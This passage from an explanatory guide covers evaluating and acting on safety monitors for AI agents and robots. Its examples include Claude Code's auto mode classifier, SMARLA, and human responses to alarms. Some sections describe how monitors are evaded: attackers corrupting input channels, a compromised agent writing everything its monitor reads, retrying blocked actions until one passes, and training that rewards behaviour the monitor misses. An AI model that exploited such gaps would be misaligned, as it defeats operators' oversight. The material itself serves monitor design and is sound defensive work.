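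Shared errors are hard to spot because the two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of them without labels by giving both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose they both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejects the true statement, which makes its answers consistent but wrong. The result is therefore a minimum for the shared error rate, and a low figure is no evidence that the models are independent.

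### When an attacker controls the monitor's inputs

The errors discussed so far occur when the monitor misjudges accurate inputs, but an attacker may be able to change the inputs themselves. Engineers can measure the rate of random sensor errors and use it to bound the risk. Al-Eryani argues that deliberate corruption has no such rate, because the attacker chooses when and how the readings are wrong. The guarantee then holds fully up to a certain number of corrupted channels and fails suddenly beyond it.

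Suppose four thermometers measure the same tank, which is dangerous above 70°C, and an attacker controls two of them. If two read 60°C and two read 80°C, the monitor can't determine which pair is false. With a fifth thermometer, the three accurate ones would always outnumber the two the attacker controls.

Al-Eryani's theorem extends this to systems in which each channel measures something different. If an attacker can corrupt $q$ channels, the measurements left after removing any $2q$ channels must still be enough to determine whether the system is safe. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that must not interrupt the controller without cause, provided that the measurements are noise-free and the controller can reach the states that the attack would hide. With noise, the condition is still necessary, but meeting it no longer gives certainty.

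Channels that an attacker can't influence are especially useful. In Al-Eryani's simulated mobile network, three trusted counters inside the base stations were enough to determine the network's state. With them, the system could tolerate the corruption of all six untrusted channels instead of only two.

Without enough trusted channels, a monitor can still keep the system safe by switching to the backup whenever at least one state that fits the readings is dangerous. In the simulation, where the load had to stay within 1 unit of its target, this cautious monitor kept the deviation to 0.58, while a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation let it reach 52.9. But the attacker can then force the system onto its backup at will, causing a loss of service instead of a safety failure.

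The same argument applies to monitors that only read messages from the agents they watch. If a single compromised agent can write everything the monitor reads, it can defeat the monitor, however accurate the monitor is on honest mistakes. For software agents, this is a reason to give the monitor records that the agent can't edit, such as the operating system's log.

### What a designer can do

The test cases should come from the monitored system's own behaviour, with the goals, working conditions and number of retries it will have in use. A miss rate measured on single proposals is a poor guide to how often unsafe actions will get past the monitor when an agent may rephrase a blocked action 50 times, so the developer should either test with those retries or limit them. Experts then label a sample of both the approved and the blocked actions.

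Evaluators should report results for the system and monitor together. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring safety gain (the improvement the monitor brings), residual hazard (the danger that remains with it in place), and availability cost (the useful operation lost to its interventions). In Terrosi and colleagues' test with twice the vehicles, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre for version 2 and 0.31 for version 5. The decision about which version to release should be based on the crashes that remained, which were 0.17 per kilometre for version 2 and 0.20 for version 5.

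Developers need to repeat this test after every update to the monitored system, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than testing the parts separately. It also becomes harder as the system improves, because unsafe cases become rarer. Running the monitor on a stored collection of old failures is a useful quick check, since a monitor that misses failures it used to catch has clearly become worse. But this check doesn't cover new kinds of failure, and a conformal bound calibrated on the old version's failures doesn't carry over to the new version. Developers may only be able to run the full test each time if they release fewer, larger updates.

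The monitor used for the final safety judgement should not be part of the training signal, even if training includes another monitor for good reason. Ju and colleagues train their robot with its safety filter on, because a filter added later changes the robot's actions and takes it into states it never met in training. A developer can keep that benefit by using one critic in training and reserving a separate monitor for testing and operation. The separate monitor should have different data and preferably different sensors, because a copy of the training critic would miss the same unsafe behaviour. The same concern applies to language models, since training a model to satisfy its own monitor can reward unsafe behaviour that the monitor misses as well as safe behaviour.

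Even a reserved monitor can indirectly influence which version of a system is selected. If a developer trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that version may be the safest, or its failures may be the ones the monitor is worst at detecting. Having experts label a random sample of the actions the monitor approved for each version can help distinguish between these explanations.

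## Decide what to do with each verdict

An operator who knows how often a verdict is wrong still has to weigh that chance against the consequences of each possible response. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) distinguishes the verdict from the response for monitors that inspect a robot's planned movements. An alarm is not in itself a decision to block the plan, nor does the absence of an alarm authorise the robot to go ahead.

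### When to rely on "safe"

Let $p$ be the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, $L$ the cost of the harm if it is, and $c$ the cost of checking. Relying on the verdict costs $pL$ on average. Checking costs $c$ every time, but if the check always finds the danger, there is no further loss. Relying is therefore cheaper if

$$pL<c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{L}{c}<\frac{1}{p}.$$

For Claude Code's auto mode, $p$, the chance that an action judged "safe" is actually unsafe, was about one in 5,900, assuming one action in 1,000 is unsafe. At that rate, a check that takes \$1 of someone's time is worth making only if a miss would cost more than \$5,900. If the agent is editing a scratch file that would cost \$50 to restore, relying on "safe" costs less than one cent on average. If it is changing a customer database whose loss would cost \$500,000, the average cost is about \$85, so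 the operator should pay for the check.

The break-even cost is only as certain as $p$. The confidence interval for auto mode's miss rate put $p$ between one in 12,100 and one in 3,300, so the break-even cost could be between \$3,300 and \$12,100. If one action in 100 is unsafe, the break-even cost falls to about \$580.

If a check catches only a share $r$ of the dangers that the monitor passed, the rule becomes $prL<c$. In Anthropic's approval study, testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. At that rate, paying a person one dollar for a quick look is worthwhile only if a miss would cost at least about \$114,000. An operator with that much at stake needs a better check, such as a careful review by someone who knows the system.

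Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who in effect follows this rule. The engineer uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's changes on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Forbidding a command sacrifices only the benefit of running it, so this option loses the least when a command is rarely useful and very harmful when wrong. Users can also reduce $L$ by running the agent in an isolated environment, where a miss can do less damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends this.

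### When to obey "unsafe"

Let $q$ be the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is right, and $F$ the cost of using the fallback when nothing is wrong. Obeying the verdict costs $(1-q)F$ on average, ignoring it costs $qL$, and checking it costs $c$. The operator should obey without checking if

$$(1-q)F<c\quad\text{and}\quad(1-q)F<qL.$$

An "unsafe" verdict can be worth obeying even if such verdicts are usually wrong. At a base rate of one in 1,000, only 17% of auto mode's "unsafe" verdicts are right. But a blocked action normally just makes Claude look for another approach, and the user gets a prompt only if Claude keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks. If a needless block wastes five cents of computing, obeying the verdict costs about four cents on average, much less than paying someone a dollar to check it. If a needless block would halt a job worth \$100, obeying costs \$83 on average,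 so someone should check first.

The two rules use different probabilities and different costs, so a monitor can pass one and fail the other. If a miss costs \$1,000, a needless stop \$20 and a check \$1, relying on one of auto mode's "safe" verdicts costs 17 cents on average, while obeying an "unsafe" verdict costs nearly \$17. The operator should accept the "safe" verdicts and check the "unsafe" ones.

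The reverse happens with the GPT-4o email filter whose conformal threshold cut false alarms to 0.1% but let through 43.6% of malicious or unwanted messages. If half of all messages were of that kind, 99.8% of its "unsafe" verdicts would be right, but 30% of its "safe" verdicts would be wrong. A verified certificate's "safe" verdict, by contrast, has a proof behind it, while its "unsafe" verdict may only mean that the proof doesn't cover that state.

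### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A monitor that follows a run step by step gathers more evidence the longer it waits, but waiting leaves less time for the fallback. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) studies when a prediction is firm enough to act on.

SMARLA monitors reinforcement learning agents. At each step, the agent estimates the future reward for every available action, called the action's Q-value. SMARLA divides the Q-values by a chosen width, rounds them up, and treats states with the same results as one. With a width of 5, for example, Q-values of 11 and 14 both become 3. In one task, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

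A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation. Its input is a list of the groups that the run has visited so far. If $\bar X$ is the average of the $m$ trees' predictions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

$$\bar X\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

(The paper's next formula leaves out the 1.96, apparently by mistake.)

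Suppose 100 trees give an average of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare three alarms, which go off when the upper bound, the average or the lower bound, respectively, reaches 0.5. Only the first would go off here.

The paper interprets the interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true probability of a violation. That claim is too strong, because the interval narrows as the developer adds trees, even without new data. With 400 trees it would run from 0.42 to 0.48, and the alarm would not go off. The trees are also all trained on the same past runs, so they can agree and still be wrong. The interval is better understood as a way to raise the alarm earlier when the trees disagree.

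The researchers tested the triggers on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must not roll too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must climb a hill without crossing the left edge. The highway task is to drive fast on three lanes without a collision. The table gives the average step at which the alarm came and the number of steps then left before the violation:

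| Task | Trigger | Step of alarm | Steps left, average | Steps left, minimum | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 41 | 105 | 67 | 11 |
| Cart-Pole | Estimate | 49 | 96 | 46 | 2 |
| Cart-Pole | Lower bound | 57 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Mountain-Car | Upper bound | 21 | 74 | 57 | 2 |
| Mountain-Car | Estimate | 33 | 63 | 32 | 1 |
| Mountain-Car | Lower bound | 44 | 51 | 19 | 1 |
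| Highway | Upper bound | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 | 46 |
| Highway | Estimate | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1 | 40 |
| Highway | Lower bound | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 | 38 |

With the upper-bound trigger, SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car. The minimum warning time before a violation matters more than the average. A fallback that needs 30 steps to bring the cart back would always have had enough time with the upper-bound trigger, but the lower-bound trigger sometimes left only eight steps.

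On the highway, SMARLA missed 19 of 59 collisions. Only 40 of its 86 alarms were right, and about 2% of the runs without an alarm ended in a collision, compared with 6% of all runs. The lower-bound trigger can never sound before the upper-bound trigger in the same run. It looks faster than the others on this task probably because it caught fewer collisions, and those were the obvious ones. Counting how often a run visited each group, instead of only whether it did, made predictions more accurate late in the run. With these counts, however, the upper-bound trigger sounded about two steps later and gave 67 false alarms.

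Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%, and found that 50% gave the best balance between early warnings and errors. The costs can point to a quite different threshold. If $P$ is the probability of a violation and there is no time for a check, using the fallback is cheaper when $PL>(1-P)F$, which gives

$$P>\frac{F}{F+L}.$$

A threshold of 50% on the predicted probability of a violation is right only if a violation is as bad as a needless fallback. If a violation is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

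### Why the simulator doesn't settle the choice

The researchers preferred the upper-bound trigger because it added few false alarms in these tasks. It could be a worse choice where violations are rarer. In Cart-Pole, about 10% of runs were unsafe, and 90% of the upper-bound trigger's alarms were correct. If one run in 10,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would make fewer than 1% of its alarms correct, and an operator might well prefer a trigger that fires later.

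The tests also never used a fallback. The researchers let each run continue after the alarm to record how it ended. The results therefore show how much time was left before the violation, but not whether anything could have prevented it.

SMARLA may also encounter groups of states that were absent from its training runs. It ignored them in these tests, which worked because there were few. A new environment could have many, and the paper's more cautious alternative is to stop the agent whenever one appears. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend comparing thresholds again for the environment where the agent will work.

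### Choosing a fallback

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the fallback is safe from the current state and has time to work. The alarm must come early enough to cover both the delay before the fallback starts and the time the fallback takes to finish. At 20 metres per second, the braking car needs another 20 metres to stop for each second of delay.

*MarMot* (2023) tests monitors on recordings from a small rover that steers by camera. Every monitor performed much worse once the researchers allowed for a delay of one or two seconds between the alarm and the response.

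A backup controller can respond almost at once and keep the system working, so it is usually the best choice for a vehicle or machine that can't pause. The monitor still has to raise the alarm early enough for the backup to recover the system.

Stopping is simpler, but the system has to be safe once it has stopped. A robot arm can often freeze where it is, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a drone needs a safe place to land.

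A slower oracle, such as a simulation or a large language model, may give a better answer than the monitor, but the system needs somewhere safe to wait for it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors' response times with the planning rate of a driving model that makes ten plans a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each verdict. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) combines a fast detector with a slow language model that decides whether to carry on or switch to a fallback, and which fallback to use. In its drone system, the planner allows for a maximum delay before the answer arrives. The researchers chose that maximum by querying the language model 500 times and recording its response times.

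Sometimes the monitor doesn't return a verdict in time. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when this happens and allowing lower-risk ones, which are logged and reviewed later. After repeated timeouts, the whole system switches to a restricted mode.

A person is the best fallback for questions about intent, such as whether a user meant to include a colleague's files. Software agents can usually wait for the answer, but people respond slowly and become less attentive as prompts accumulate.

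### Whether detection made a robot safer

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested how much a detector of unfamiliar situations could help a simulated robot arm that had learned to move a box to a target. Under normal conditions the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. The researchers then ran five altered versions of the task 100 times each. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

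All three detectors did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for telling changed conditions from normal ones. But this measure doesn't account for whether the change was dangerous or whether the alarm came in time.

To find each deadline, the researchers replayed every dangerous run and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer dropped. On average, the arm had to freeze between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before this deadline. These are the results for the best detector, which predicts the robot's next state and looks for large errors (the counts of timely alarms follow from the paper's percentages):

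| Change | AUROC | Runs with a drop | Preventable by freezing | Alarm in time | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as wide, deep and high | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 100% |

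Freezing the arm at the alarm would have prevented about 122 of the 198 drops, but it would also have interrupted about three quarters of the harmless runs. Under these changed conditions, an alarm was no evidence of danger, because alarms were at least as common in harmless runs as timely alarms were in dangerous ones. An operator who knew that the box had changed could have done better by switching the robot off.

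As Haider and colleagues put it, detection is useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe. With the moving box, freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of 68 drops, however early it began, presumably because the box kept sliding whether or not the arm moved. A better detector wouldn't have prevented the other 41.

### Measuring the whole arrangement

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* defines its three measures by comparing what happens with the monitor, without it, and with a perfect perception system. Let $S$ be a score for safety and $M$ a score for progress on the task, both averaged over the test cases. Then

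$$\text{safety gain}=S_{\text{monitor}}-S_{\text{none}},\qquad \text{residual hazard}=S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{monitor}},$$

$$\text{availability cost}=M_{\text{none}}-M_{\text{monitor}}.$$

The first two add up to all the danger that perception errors cause without the monitor.

In the paper's driving example, a simulated car brakes when it detects a pedestrian. A monitor also stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if an object appears more suddenly than is plausible. The researchers ran 53 drives with faults such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor looked good when they scored it on how well it spotted detection errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065.

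Scoring the monitor on accidents gave a much worse result. Without the monitor, 15% of drives ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these, so the safety gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075. The availability cost was 0.80 because the simulated car never moved again after an emergency stop, so a single false alarm early in a drive ended it.

The comparison should also include not running the system. Suppose a full drive is worth 1 and an accident is a loss of $a$. With these figures, driving without the monitor loses $0.15a$, driving with it loses $0.075a+0.8$, and staying parked loses at most 1. The monitor beats driving without it only if $a$ is above 10.7, but staying parked beats the monitor once $a$ is above 2.7, so the monitor is never the best of the three. This might change if the car slowed down and then carried on.

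False alarms can even reduce safety. In another of the paper's examples, a monitor checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on its verdicts alone, but a gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when scored on where the drone landed.

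### How people respond to alarms and silence

When a person acts on the verdicts, their habits also affect the result. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often a silent alarm means there is no danger.

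*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more closely and did worse at tracking, but when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm.

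False alarms weakened both habits. Students who had experienced them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had to notice the failure unaided. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with alarms that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit after a red or green cue indicated whether it was there. The students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but not when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both cases. Making green cues less accurate had no clear effect on how students responded to red ones. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided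 visual scanning* (2014) reached the same conclusion.

People may fear misses more than false alarms, and so become cautious whenever the system seems unreliable. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a cue in every aided trial and told them after each one whether they had been right. Caution didn't help the students, who would have done better in every condition by always following the cue.

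Both experiments used short laboratory tasks in which half the trials contained a target or a failure. Real alarms are often right far less than 75% of the time, so the loss of trust could be worse in practice. The harm from a false alarm, $F$, should therefore include slower responses to later alarms and the attention people spend double-checking when no alarm has sounded. If most alarms are false, it may be better to filter them with a second automatic check before they reach a person.

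### Checklist

Before relying on a "safe" verdict without a check, an operator should have:

- labels that cover the harm in question, and a sample that experts have relabelled
- a miss rate with its confidence interval, measured on unsafe actions by the current version of the monitored system, or a proof together with evidence that its model fits the real system
- separate miss rates for the most costly kinds of unsafe case
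- a base rate from an audit that included allowed actions, and the resulting chance $p$ that "safe" is wrong
- a reason to think that this case isn't one of the doubtful ones, such as a tested rejection rule that accepts it
- a recent random sample of "safe" verdicts with correct labels, and no unexplained shift alarm since then
- evidence that the monitored system can't alter the monitor's inputs or keep retrying until an unsafe action passes
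- an estimate of the cost of a miss that keeps $pL$ below the cost of a check

Before obeying an "unsafe" verdict without a check, the operator should have:

- a false alarm rate from ordinary use, and the share $q$ of alarms that are right at the real base rate
- an estimate of what a needless fallback costs, including lost trust, that keeps $(1-q)F$ below both $qL$ and the cost of a check
- tests of the fallback from the states in which alarms actually occur
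- the shortest warning times as well as the average, compared with the time the fallback needs
- a rule for what happens if the fallback fails or the oracle doesn't answer
- the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost of the whole arrangement, compared with having no monitor and with not running the system
- if people respond to the alarms, records of how often and how quickly they act on real ones
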